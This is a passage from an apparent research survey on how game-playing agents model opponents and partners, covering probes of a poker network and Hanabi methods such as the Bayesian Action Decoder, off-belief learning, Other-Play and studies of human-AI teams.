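Exploitability would be a better measure, and Kuhn and Leduc are small enough that it can be calculated exactly for a fixed strategy. If an agent adapts, an opponent could also deliberately play badly for a while to provoke a response and then take advantage of it. Johanson and colleagues limited the exploitability of each response in advance. AlphaExploitem has no such limit and relies only on having trained against strong and adaptive opponents.

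### Hand strength in a network's activations

None of these results shows how a trained network represents an opponent. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) used probes to look for beliefs inside a poker network, although their network learned to fill in missing parts of game records and never played for reward. It has the design of GPT-2, an early language model, and was trained on more than two million synthetic hands of six-player hold'em. The simulated players based their actions on their estimated chance of winning and on randomly assigned habits, such as how often they bluffed.

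The researchers used probes to predict a hand's rank, such as a pair or two pairs, given the cards on the table, and its equity, or chance of winning. A linear probe identified the rank about 80% of the time and a nonlinear one about 98%. The researchers estimated equity by simulation, with all the other players' private cards hidden. A nonlinear probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with these estimates, so they accounted for roughly a third of the variation.

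The result for rank is hard to interpret without a probe on the raw input, because the cards in the record determine the rank. The nonlinear probe, which did much better than the linear one, may have computed the rank from the cards instead of reading it from the model. Both properties were easiest to read in the early layers. Kamel and colleagues suggest that later layers discard information that isn't used for prediction. The early layers may also contain the cards in a form that is convenient for the probes.

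Equity is closer to a belief because it involves uncertainty, but the label used here depends only on one player's cards and the cards on the table, so it does not measure what the network infers from an opponent's bets. In the example at the start, the chance that a call wins falls from a third to 7% if the opponent rarely bluffs, even though the player's cards stay the same. To find a range in the network, a probe would have to recover this kind of change.

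Kamel and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect such beliefs. The best prediction of the next event in a hand is an average over the possible hidden cards, weighted by their probabilities, so a network would benefit from tracking those probabilities. They also show that the chance of any future event is a weighted sum of the probabilities of the possible hidden states. If the network stores these probabilities directly, equity should therefore be easy to read with a linear probe, but the reported correlation comes from a nonlinear probe. An appendix mentions probes for ranges and causal interventions along the probes' directions but gives no results for either.

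They did not probe for playing style, although the simulator's settings would have provided exact labels. The network may have gained little from learning it, because the simulator assigned new habits to every player at the start of each hand. The network could therefore learn about a player only from a few actions in the same hand. Testing for a model of a particular opponent would require records of the same players over many hands.

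This work does not yet include a probe of a poker player trained for reward. Murgoci and colleagues do not examine the session summary inside AlphaExploitem, which is the obvious place to look for an implicit model of the opponent. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues came closest when they used a linear probe to identify opponents from MIX's summary, but they had trained MIX's encoders on prediction tasks.

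AlphaExploitem would suit such an experiment because its hand-made opponents take each action with a known probability. A researcher could train a linear probe to estimate how often an opponent raises, test it on opponents left out of the probe's training, and compare its estimates with a simple count of raises in past hands. Changing the estimate inside the network should change how often the agent calls. In the example, an agent that expects more bluffs should call more often with a hand that beats only bluffs, but play its strongest hands much the same way.

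## Hanabi: inferring hidden cards from a partner's choices

In Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five people, players can see their teammates' cards but not their own. Teammates want each other to know what they hold, but the rules allow very little communication. In poker, by contrast, the hidden cards belong to opponents, and a player has to infer them from bets that are sometimes bluffs.

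The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team builds one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for every card it adds, so a perfect score is 25. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards that only the partner can see. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out every card of that kind in a teammate's hand. Each hint uses one of the team's eight hint tokens, and the team regains one when it discards a card or completes a stack. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that doesn't fit its stack, and it scores zero if it loses all three.

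In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. Identifying a card fully usually takes two hints, and the team has 25 cards to play. Some hints cover several cards, but there are still too few hints to identify every card fully. Good players therefore learn more from a hint by asking why their partner chose it.

### One red card

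Suppose that, on the first turn, the partner points to one card in the player's hand and says it is red. The player sees no red cards in the partner's hand. The deck has ten red cards, and only the three red 1s are playable, so by deck counts alone the card is playable with probability 3/10.

If the partner gives hints only about playable cards, the card is certainly a red 1. If the partner picks hints at random, without regard to the card's rank, the probability stays at 3/10. More generally, suppose the partner is $k$ times as likely to give this hint when the card is a 1 as when it is any other red card. Bayes' rule then gives

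$$P(\text{red 1} \mid \text{hint}) = \frac{3k}{3k+7},$$

which is 68% for $k = 5$ and 90% for $k = 20$.

The hint and its literal content are the same in every case, but the hint's value depends on the player's model of the partner, just as a range in poker depends on the assumed strategy. If a player expects the convention but the partner hints at random, the player will play the wrong card seven times in ten and lose a life each time. A player who overlooks a real convention loses less, but has to wait for a second hint.

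Human players take this kind of reasoning further. Bard and colleagues describe a tactic called the finesse, which needs at least three players and gets two cards played with one hint. Ana tells Cleo that one of her cards is a 2. The white 2 is playable, so Cleo will probably assume that her card is the white 2. It is the red 2, and nobody has played the red 1 yet. Ben, whose turn comes before Cleo's, can see that she is about to make a mistake. Ana's hint makes sense only if Ben has the red 1, so he plays his newest card, and Cleo then plays her red 2 on top of it.

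Ben has to attribute a false belief to Cleo and trust that Ana foresaw his reasoning. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) uses formal logic and a simplified finesse to illustrate why it matters what players know about one another's strategies and what they know about that knowledge.

### A belief that both players can compute

Reasoning about what a partner believes about one's own beliefs can go on forever. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018) avoids this with a public belief, a probability distribution over all the hidden cards given only what every player can observe: the stacks, discards, hints and past moves. Each player can compute it separately and get the same answer.

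To use this belief, the Bayesian Action Decoder (BAD) imagines a coordinator who sees the public information but nobody's cards. Before each turn, the coordinator announces a rule that gives an action for every hand the acting player might see. The acting player looks at the partner's cards and follows the rule. Since everyone knows the rule, the action rules out every hand for which the rule prescribed something else. If $f$ is the partner's hand, $\hat\pi$ the rule and $u$ the action, the update is

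$$P(f \mid u) \propto \mathbf{1}[\hat\pi(f) = u]\, P(f).$$

For the red card, the rule might be "hint red if the card is a red 1, and otherwise hint its rank". A red hint then shows that the card is a red 1. A rank hint gives the card's rank and also rules out a red 1.

The coordinator is a neural network trained on reward, and every player runs a copy of it. Learning requires trying different actions, but players can only communicate if their behaviour is predictable. In BAD, the coordinator therefore chooses a rule at random, and that rule determines the player's action. The players share a random seed, so they all know which rule the coordinator picked.

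An exact public belief would be far too large because two players can start with about $6.2 \times 10^{13}$ combinations of hands. BAD instead stores a separate distribution for each card and estimates the effect of each action from thousands of sampled hands. After each update, it adjusts the distributions to account for cards that are probably elsewhere.

In two-player self-play, BAD averaged 24.17 points, while a recurrent network given a belief based only on hints and card counts averaged 23.92. Both teams kept their points after losing their last life. Foerster and colleagues also measured how well the beliefs predicted the true hands, using cross-entropy (the average negative log probability given to the correct card). BAD's public belief had about 40% less uncertainty than one based on hints and counts. The paper also describes this as 40% of the information coming from conventions,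 but the figure is a share of the uncertainty that remains after hints and counts, not of all the information.

BAD's model of its partner combines learned rules for choosing actions with a hand-written procedure that uses those rules to infer hidden cards. The procedure has access to the partner's exact policy because the partner runs the same network with the same seed. With any other partner, it could rule out the true hand.

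### Learning to interpret actions without computing a belief

Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, drop the public belief and use a recurrent network for the inference. During training, a player sometimes explores by taking a random action to see what happens, and its partner can't tell a random hint from a deliberate one. The Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) addresses this problem.

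Exploration does the most harm to conventions about rare situations. Suppose the partner hints red whenever the card is a red 1 and only then, except that 10% of the time it picks one of 20 actions at random. The red hint then has probability 0.905 if the card is a red 1 and 0.005 if it isn't. A player who initially thought there was a 30% chance of a red 1 is still 99% sure after the hint. But if the partner reserves a signal for a situation with a prior probability of 1%, the same randomness leaves the player only 65% sure.

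In SAD, a player's network also outputs its greedy action, the one with the highest estimated value. The environment carries out the action the player chose, random or not, but the partner receives the greedy action as an extra input. Players can share the greedy action this way only in training. In testing, they stop exploring, so the action they take is the greedy one.

Hu and Foerster also tried adding a task in which the network learns to predict hidden information from what it has observed. For each card in its hand, the network predicts whether the card is playable, safe to discard or neither for certain, so it doesn't have to identify the card. This task gives the network a partly explicit belief about its hand, because designers supplied the labels, but doesn't require it to predict anything about the partner.

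The effects on the score were mixed. The greedy-action input raised the five-player average from 21.18 to 22.06, but the two-player average only from 23.83 to 23.87. Also adding the prediction task raised the two-player average to 24.02 but lowered the five-player average to 21.47. Hu, Lerer and colleagues retrained the two-player agents with much more data in *Off-Belief Learning* (2021). The plain version then scored 24.27, and adding either the greedy-action input or the prediction task gave 24.26. Both additions had apparently helped the network learn faster, but it could reach the same score without them. The prediction task still improved play between separately trained agents.

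Hu and Foerster describe the recurrent network as forming implicit beliefs. The scores are consistent with this but don't test it, because they don't measure what the network's memory contains.

### Predicting one's own hand for search

A player can also improve on a trained policy by searching before each move. It samples hands it might be holding, simulates how the game would continue after each possible action, and takes the action with the best average result. It draws these samples from its belief, a probability distribution over its possible hands. An earlier method, SPARTA, computes this belief exactly. For every possible hand, it works out what the partner would have done at each step on seeing that hand, and eliminates the hand if the partner did something else.

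With 25 kinds of card, there are up to about ten million possible hands of five and six billion of seven. In *Learned Belief Search* (2021), Hu, Lerer and colleagues replace this list with a network that predicts the player's hand one card at a time, from oldest to newest:

$$P(c_1, \ldots, c_n \mid \tau) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(c_i \mid c_1, \ldots, c_{i-1}, \tau),$$

where $\tau$ is everything the player has observed and done. The network trains on games played by a fixed policy, with the true hands as labels. Nobody tells it what a hint means. If the policy hints red mostly for playable cards, the network picks this up from the examples.

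In the standard game, the policy averaged 24.08 points without search, 24.52 when search used exact beliefs, and 24.48 when it used learned ones. A game took 215 seconds with exact beliefs and 47 with learned ones. With seven cards per hand, search with exact beliefs ran out of memory, while search with learned beliefs raised the average score from 23.67 to 24.26.

Hu and colleagues tested the learned belief in 1,000 games, again by cross-entropy. It predicted cards considerably better than a belief based on hints and counts, so it had learned something from the partner's choices. It was less accurate than the exact belief, especially late in the game. Having both comparisons is unusual and useful because they show how well the literal information alone predicts the hand and the most that anyone could infer about it from this partner's behaviour.

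The belief is accurate only if the partner follows the policy from the training games. When both players searched independently, each sometimes departed from that policy, and the other interpreted the unusual moves as normal ones. Because each player's model of its partner was slightly wrong, they lost part of the benefit of searching and averaged 24.34 points, compared with 24.48 when only one player searched.

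### Off-belief learning

These methods use the same partner policy to interpret past moves and to predict future ones. Hu and colleagues separate the two in off-belief learning. The player assumes that a fixed base policy $\pi_0$ made all the past moves, and that everyone will follow the new policy $\pi_1$ from now on. The value of action $a$ is then

$$Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a \mid \tau^i) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}(\tau^i)}\big[R(s,a) + V^{\pi_1}(\tau')\big].$$

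Here $\tau^i$ is what player $i$ has seen and done, and $\tau$ is a full history of the game, including the hidden cards. The belief $\mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}$ gives the probability of each full history, assuming all moves so far came from $\pi_0$. $R$ is the immediate reward, $\tau'$ is the history after the action, and $V^{\pi_1}$ is the expected reward from $\tau'$ onward if everyone follows $\pi_1$. The new policy favours actions with high values.

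Suppose $\pi_0$ acts at random. A random partner's hints carry no hidden meaning, so the probability for the red card stays at 3/10. But the player expects its partner to use literal information well later on, so giving helpful hints is still worthwhile. At the start of the game, for example, a player can point out the partner's 1s, because any 1 is playable whatever its colour. Such a policy is called grounded because it relies only on what hints literally reveal.

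A best response to a random partner would be much less useful, because it would also be optimized for random moves in the future. Hu and colleagues show the difference with a small game. Alice sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog. She can switch on a light, end the game for 1 point, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet too. Bob can then guess which pet it is, winning 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or end the game for half a point.

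In self-play, Alice and Bob learn a code such as "light on means dog", which lets Bob guess the pet correctly and score 10. Half of the separately trained pairs learn the opposite code, so mixed pairs score either 10 or −10. With off-belief learning, Bob treats the light as random. A guess would then be worth 0 on average, so he would end the game for half a point. If Alice removes the barrier, she loses 5 points but Bob can see the pet and guess correctly. They score $10 - 5 = 5$, which makes this her best option. If Alice instead expected Bob to act randomly, she would end the game for 1 point, because seeing the pet wouldn't improve his guess.

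Off-belief learning also avoids a circularity in self-play, where the meaning of a hint depends on the partner's policy and the best policy depends on what hints mean. Many conventions are self-consistent, and chance decides which one a pair learns. Fixing $\pi_0$ in advance fixes the meaning of every past move, and therefore players' beliefs about the hidden cards. The best final move then depends only on these beliefs, the best move before it depends on the beliefs and the final move, and so on back to the start. Hu and colleagues use this argument to prove that each $\pi_0$ leads to exactly one $\pi_1$. The proof requires that players move in turn and that the policy choose actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q/T}$ for a fixed $T > 0$.

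In practice, Hu and colleagues first train a belief model on games played by $\pi_0$, using the method from learned belief search. During training, the player samples a hand from this model, then simulates its own action with that hand and the partner's reply under the current $\pi_1$. The player learns from the result of this simulated turn. Hu and colleagues point out that giving an ordinary learner the grounded belief as an input wouldn't be enough, because players could still develop conventions on top of it.

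In two-player Hanabi, the grounded policy scored 20.92, so a team can earn most of the points without any conventions. Separately trained copies scored almost the same when paired with each other, as expected from the theory.

### Building conventions in levels

Repeating the method with the grounded policy, level 1, as the new $\pi_0$ produces a level-2 player, which interprets hints as though a level-1 player had given them. Level 3 does the same with level 2, and so on.

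The red card shows how a convention can develop. Suppose a level-1 player is five times as likely to give the red hint for a 1 as for any other red card, because information about playable cards is more useful. A level-2 player who receives the hint is then 68% sure that the card is playable, and may risk a life by playing it. A level-2 player who gives hints can foresee this, and so has a reason to avoid the red hint when the card isn't playable. At level 3, the hint is therefore stronger evidence that the card is playable, and the convention becomes firmer.

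Hu and colleagues traced some real conventions to a similar origin. The level-1 player sometimes gives a card's colour before its rank and sometimes the reverse, depending on which is more likely to leave the partner with a playable card. The order therefore reveals something about the card, and the level-2 belief model learns to use it. Each further level reinforces the pattern and adds detail.

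Self-play scores rose from 20.92 at level 1 to 23.41, 23.93 and 24.10 at the next three levels, so the conventions at level 4 add a little over three points per game over level 1. Unlike the codes that arise in self-play, these conventions come from habits that were already useful at the level below. The guarantee of a single outcome is weaker in practice. In the game with the pet, training runs began to differ at higher levels because small errors in one level's beliefs grew in the next.

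### A hand-written hierarchy of beliefs

*Theory of Mind for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Hanabi* (Fuchs, Chadwick and colleagues, 2021) also gives its players levels of belief, but defines the levels differently. Level 0 is the player's belief about its own hand. Level 1 is its estimate of what its partner believes about the partner's own hand. The players compute both using formulas written by people.

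Level 0 uses only hints and card counts. Suppose a player knows that two of its cards are red and that neither is a 1 or a 2. Five red cards remain possible: two 3s, two 4s and a 5. The probability that the first card is a 3 and the second a 4 is $\tfrac25 \times \tfrac24 = \tfrac15$. (A worked example in the paper's appendix uses 1/4 as the second factor, apparently by mistake.) To save time, the players treat the cards as independent, which gives $\tfrac25 \times \tfrac25 = 0.16$.

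Level 1 is harder because the partner can see the player's cards and the player can't. If the player holds the red 5, for example, the partner knows that it doesn't hold that card itself. The player therefore assumes it holds its most likely hand and calculates what the partner would believe on seeing it. Averaging over many possible hands would be more accurate, but it was slow, and small samples gave poor estimates.

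Neither level accounts for why the partner gave a hint. The probability for the red card stays at 3/10 at level 0, and a player at level 1 would expect its partner to be equally unsure about a red card in the partner's own hand. Each added level here adds a point of view, while in off-belief learning it adds further conclusions drawn from the partner's choices. A network that receives the hand-written beliefs can still develop conventions through training, but the beliefs themselves will not include those conventions.

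Fuchs and colleagues used the level-1 estimate to reward hints that move the partner's estimated belief towards the truth. The player can measure how far a hint does this because it can see its partner's real cards. The table gives average scores in self-play after 100 million steps of training. Rainbow is a standard reinforcement learning method that doesn't estimate these beliefs.

| Player | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
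|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 20.64 | 18.71 | 18.00 | 15.26 |
| Level 0 | 21.55 | 19.78 | 17.40 | 18.87 |
| Level 1 | 21.43 | 19.76 | 19.13 | 18.49 |

Estimating the partner's belief clearly raised the average score only with four players. Fuchs and colleagues also report that the nested beliefs improved on Rainbow only when combined with the reward for hints. Too large a reward lowered performance, and they suspect that players then used up their hint tokens trying to reveal each other's whole hands.

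### What the players' moves reveal

Researchers have also looked for conventions directly in the games. After one BAD player hinted red or yellow, the other played its newest card over 80% of the time. This convention is efficient because a player usually knows least about its newest card. All of the best agents that Foerster and colleagues examined used two colours for this message. This may be because players can only name a colour in their partner's hand. A random hand of five contains a red card 69% of the time, but a red or yellow card 93% of the time.

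After a white or blue hint, the partner discarded its newest card in over 25% of cases. This is weaker evidence of a convention, because BAD players discard their newest card by default and the paper doesn't report how often they do so after other moves. A fuller test would compare responses to every hint and separate hints that include the newest card from those that don't.

David Wu, who wrote a strong hand-coded Hanabi program called FireFlower, studied some of BAD's games along with its public beliefs. He noticed that players protected a valuable newest card so consistently that the partner could infer from almost any other action that the card was not a 5. In one game, a discard implied that one card in the partner's hand was almost certainly red, although this was not immediately useful. He also found a late hint that made the public belief less accurate, after which the partner discarded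 a useful 4. These are one expert's impressions of a few games, but they show conventions that a count of responses to hints would miss.

Hu and colleagues measured how much their own agents literally knew about each card they played. The grounded policy knew both colour and rank for more than 60% of the cards, and only the rank for about 28%. Cards in the second group were often playable whatever their colour. Higher levels relied less on complete information, and level 4 was the most similar to a network trained to imitate human players in how it chose cards to play. SAD agents often played cards while literally knowing neither their colour nor their rank, yet scored highly with their usual partners, so they must have been using conventions unrelated to the literal content of the hints.

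### Beliefs about cards and beliefs about a partner

A Hanabi player could represent its own cards and, separately, what its partner believes about the partner's cards. There is good evidence that agents do the first. BAD's public belief and the learned belief models both predict hidden cards better than hints and card counts alone allow, because they also draw on the partner's choices. An accurate belief about hidden cards therefore depends on a model of how the partner behaves, but it is not a model of what the partner thinks.

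Designers also calculated or trained this belief on purpose. In learned belief search, the belief network is separate from the one that chooses moves. Its accuracy shows how much a network can recover from a game's history. The player's own memory may contain less, and the Hanabi agents in Tessera and colleagues' audit gained no significant benefit from having memory.

There is much less evidence that players represent their partners' beliefs. BAD's public belief covers both hands, so it includes an estimate of what the partner could know about its own cards from public information. The partner's actual belief is more precise, because the partner can also see the player's hand. Fuchs and colleagues try to account for this, but do not report how closely their estimate matches the partner's actual belief. In both cases, the designers built the estimate into the agent. Helpful hints from a network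 trained only on reward do not show that it has formed such an estimate, because it can learn that a certain hint tends to earn a point without representing why.

A probe could test for both kinds of belief in a SAD agent's memory. For the agent's own cards, the probe would need to beat the belief from hints and counts, and could at best match the exact belief. The partner's beliefs are harder to test because the agent can see the partner's real cards. When the partner is right about its hand, a probe can score well by reading those cards from the agent's memory. The test is therefore more informative when the partner is mistaken, as Cleo is about her red 2.

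## Hanabi with unfamiliar partners

Conventions save hints in Hanabi only when both players know them. In 2019, Bard and colleagues measured the effect of mismatched conventions. They used ACHA, a reinforcement learning method that trains a recurrent network, and kept the ten best two-player agents from separate training runs. Each agent scored at least 20 points with a copy of itself, but scores dropped sharply when agents from different runs played together. Some agents scored essentially zero with every new partner. Teams of four had the same problem.

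The agents had learned different codes. One used colour hints to signal that its partner's fourth card was probably safe to discard, while another used the choice of colour to signal which card to play. A few such misunderstandings can ruin a game, because a team that misplays three cards scores zero.

These agents differed only in their random seed, which determines a network's starting weights and the chance events in its training. An agent that plays well with a partner trained from another seed may still fail with a partner trained by another algorithm, a bot that follows hand-written rules, or a person.

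### Rainbow and the rule-based bots

Rainbow, the standard reinforcement learning method that Fuchs and colleagues used as a baseline, seemed to be an exception. Bard and colleagues noticed that separately trained Rainbow agents learned almost the same strategy, mostly using rank hints to show that the partner's newest card was playable. They suspected that this was partly because a Rainbow agent has a record of only the last action, which limits how elaborate its conventions can be.

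Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2020) confirmed the observation in *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners*. Their five Rainbow agents averaged between 18.3 and 19.3 points with one another, about as many as with copies of themselves. This suggested that the agents relied on the literal content of hints and might also play well with simple bots.

When paired with seven rule-based bots, the Rainbow agents averaged only 3.7 to 4.7 points. Two of the bots would lower any partner's score, since one moves at random and the other is deliberately reckless. But even with the remaining five, the Rainbow agents averaged only 5.2 to 6.5, while those five bots averaged 12.3 to 16.1 among themselves. The Rainbow agents agreed with each other because their training reliably led to the same strategy, but that strategy did not fit well with other players' strategies.

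Canaan and colleagues then used the bots as training partners. An agent trained with all seven averaged 10.4 points with them, about what the bots averaged with copies of themselves. This agent could not identify its partner from earlier moves, so it must have learned a compromise that worked with most of the bots. It scored only 5.6 points with a copy of itself.

An agent trained only with the bot IGGI did even worse, scoring 11.0 with IGGI and 0.4 with a copy of itself. IGGI plays a card only when it is certain that the card is playable. An agent trained with it can therefore learn to treat every hint as a sign of a playable card, without learning that its own hints could mislead a partner that does the same. Two copies of such an agent constantly mislead each other. An agent trained with VDB, a bot that takes risks by playing a card if it is at least 60% likely to be playable, did better.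 It scored 14.9 with IGGI, more than the agent that had trained with IGGI.

A second paper from the same group, *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents* (Canaan, Gao and colleagues, 2020), also found that most of these agents played well only with partners they had trained with. Training with one particular partner, however, produced a much more general policy.

### Other-Play

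Some conventions are arbitrary in a precise sense. If a pair of players use red hints to mean "play your newest card", they could equally well have used blue, because swapping the colours leaves Hanabi unchanged. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, designed a training method that makes such conventions useless. (Zero-shot coordination means playing well with a separately trained partner from the first game, when the designers have agreed on a learning method but not on a strategy.)

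*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* illustrates the problem of unfamiliar partners with a game of ten levers. Two players each choose a lever without communicating, and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. In self-play, a pair settles on one of the nine and scores 1. Two players from different pairs choose the same lever only one time in nine, so they average 0.11. They could score 0.9 by both choosing the tenth lever, which is the only one that strangers can single out.

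Other-Play finds this answer by training each player with a relabelled version of its partner:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\; J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big).$$

Here $J$ is the expected score, $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' policies, and $\Phi$ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged. In the lever game, these relabellings shuffle the nine identical levers. If both players choose the tenth lever with probability $q$, their expected score is

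$$0.9\,q^2 + \tfrac{1}{9}(1-q)^2,$$

which is 0.11 at $q = 0$ and reaches its maximum of 0.9 at $q = 1$.

In Hanabi, the relabellings are the 120 ways of permuting the five colours. In each training game, the two players see the colours under different permutations. If one hints what it sees as red, the other may see a blue hint, so the pair cannot agree that red has a special meaning. This prevents them from developing the BAD players' habit of treating red and yellow hints differently from white and blue ones.

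Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to SAD, which shows each player its partner's greedy action during training. They trained twelve agents for each version, using four network designs and three seeds.

| Training method | With itself | With the other eleven agents |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

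These agents have almost the same self-play scores, but two of them might score 2.5 or 22 together. Hu and colleagues found that adding only card prediction, the extra task from the SAD paper, helped more than adding only Other-Play. They think the task encourages agents to rely on literal information.

Other-Play removes only conventions that treat one colour differently from another. A pair can still agree that any colour hint means "play your fifth card", and the least compatible agent trained with SAD and Other-Play did this. Agents with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly, while those with more complex networks developed more varied strategies. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) extends Other-Play to a wider set of transformations, which a program learns instead of being given them by a designer. Some of these transformations do more than relabel parts of the game, but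 still preserve a strategy's score.

Hu and colleagues' proof that Other-Play is the best learning method also assumes that the partner's designer uses it and that the two designers have only the rules of the game in common. People do not choose their strategies by this method, and they share habits that are not in the rules.

### Partners from another algorithm

Off-belief learning goes further than Other-Play by starting from the literal content of hints and then adding conventions in a fixed order. In the paper introducing it, Hu and colleagues tested several methods with the same set of unfamiliar partners. Rank Bot and Colour Bot were trained with reinforcement learning. Rank Bot uses rank hints to signal playable cards, while Colour Bot received extra reward for colour hints early in training. Clone Bot learned to imitate people's moves in online games. The table gives average scores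 in the two-player game.

| Method | Itself | Another seed | Rank Bot | Colour Bot | Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 7.29 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| K-level reasoning | 16.97 | 17.17 | 14.80 | 12.36 | 13.03 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
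| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

Other-Play loses more than 80% of its self-play score when paired with Colour Bot. Its training runs had all arrived at rank-based conventions, so testing agents from different seeds together could not reveal this weakness. Its high score with Rank Bot is not evidence that it works with other algorithms, because Rank Bot is itself one of the Other-Play agents.

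Off-belief learning does much better with both Colour Bot and Clone Bot. Even level 1, which attaches no hidden meaning to hints, scores five points more than Other-Play with Clone Bot. The higher levels improve on this, presumably because many players give useful information first, even if their other conventions differ. But the score with Rank Bot falls after level 2. Level 4 plays almost perfectly with an agent trained from another seed, but still loses about seven points with Clone Bot, which imitates a person. Clone Bot's own mistakes may cause some of this loss. The paper gives a comparison for the three-player game, where Clone Bot averaged 17.46 with copies of itself and 14.09 with the best off-belief agent.

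K-level reasoning has produced less consistent results. In this method, each level learns the best response to the level below, starting from random play. When the inventors of Other-Play tried it in 2020, separately trained agents scored less than 1.5 points together at each of the first three levels. The version in the table did far better, and *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) reports that agents whose levels were all trained at the same time got competitive results when paired with agents from other seeds and with a humanlike bot. The low scores in 2020 are therefore weak evidence against k-level reasoning in general.

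*A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) presents R3D2, an agent that receives the game state and the possible moves as text, so that one network can play games with two to five players. The paper reports that R3D2 can also cooperate with agents trained by other algorithms.

### Is another seed a hard enough test?

The paper introducing the Yōkai Learning Environment, the card-grouping game with private looks and hints, argues that Hanabi has become a limited test because cross-play between seeds is nearly perfect. The level-4 agents' results support this, since they lose only a third of a point when paired with another seed. But their scores with Rank Bot and Clone Bot show that Hanabi is still difficult with other kinds of partners.

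Two teams that use the same algorithm would also write different code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether such differences matter for Other-Play in Yōkai. They made 22 versions of the program by changing details such as the network design, the learning-rate schedule and the discount on future rewards, and trained each with eight seeds. They discarded the eleven versions that scored below 5 in self-play. Among the rest, agents from the same version averaged 4.89 together and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error.

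For these changes, another seed was an adequate substitute for another implementation. However, one team produced all the versions, and independent teams might also interpret an algorithm's description differently. In the earlier Hanabi experiment, network design did affect how well Other-Play agents cooperated. Wolski and colleagues note that their result may not extend to other games or methods.

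### Playing with people

Hu and colleagues also tested Other-Play with 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. Each deck was played by two people, one with each agent. People averaged 15.75 points with Other-Play and 9.15 with self-play. Other-Play scored higher in 15 of the 20 comparisons and tied in two (p = 0.004).

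These averages include points from games in which teams lost all their lives, which happened in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. Under the official rule, those games score zero, so the Other-Play agent could have averaged at most 13.75 and the self-play agent at most 3.75. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents of the same network design trained from other seeds, so its cross-play score was a poor guide to its performance with people.

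In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) asked whether people would prefer a learned agent to a rule-based one. The 29 participants played a practice game, then three games with a learned Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, the rule-based bot with the best self-play score. The order of the two agents varied, and participants did not know which one they were playing with. They rated statements such as "I understand the agent's intentions" after each game, and compared the two agents directly at the end.

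Siu and colleagues found no significant difference in score when people played with Other-Play rather than SmartBot (p = 0.709), and people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every measure, including trust and teamwork. The researchers had expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to prefer it. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, people found Other-Play, the learned agent, unpredictable and unreliable, and felt negatively about it even when the team scored well.

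The study shows that people's opinion of an agent may not match its score. It does not establish that the agents were equally good, because Hanabi scores vary widely and a sample of 29 people could miss a moderate difference. Siu and colleagues also report that more experienced players scored significantly higher with SmartBot but not with Other-Play. The two correlations, 0.25 and 0.19, are close, so this is weak evidence that experience helps only with SmartBot.

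SmartBot's success with people is surprising because it assumes that everyone follows its own rules when it tracks what each player knows. When Bard and colleagues tried to pair it with ACHA agents, SmartBot crashed because those agents made moves that it treated as impossible. Its model of a human partner must also be wrong at times. But SmartBot uses common human conventions, so a person can understand most of its hints and gradually learn the rest.

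A larger study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), had 241 participants and tested agents that included SmartBot, a random player and three levels of off-belief learning. The variety of an agent's actions and how well it played with other AI agents were both better predictors of people's preferences than the team's final score. Cross-play between agents therefore still helps predict human preferences, and not only through its effect on the score.

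### Agents built around human play

Some designers start with a model of a person instead of trying to avoid arbitrary conventions. In 2017, Markus Eger and colleagues built the intentional agent, a rule-based agent with a hand-built model of the human player. It chooses hints by considering how a person would interpret them, and assumes that a person's hints are meant to communicate something useful. It is one of the few agents that do better with people than with themselves; Siu and colleagues list its published scores as 12.6 with a copy of itself and about 15 with people.

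Its score with people is close to Other-Play's 15.75, although Other-Play scores almost twice as high in self-play. The two results come from different groups of people and different test conditions, so they don't show which agent is the better partner. A similar rule-based agent also averaged about 15, and people were more likely to mistake it for a human.

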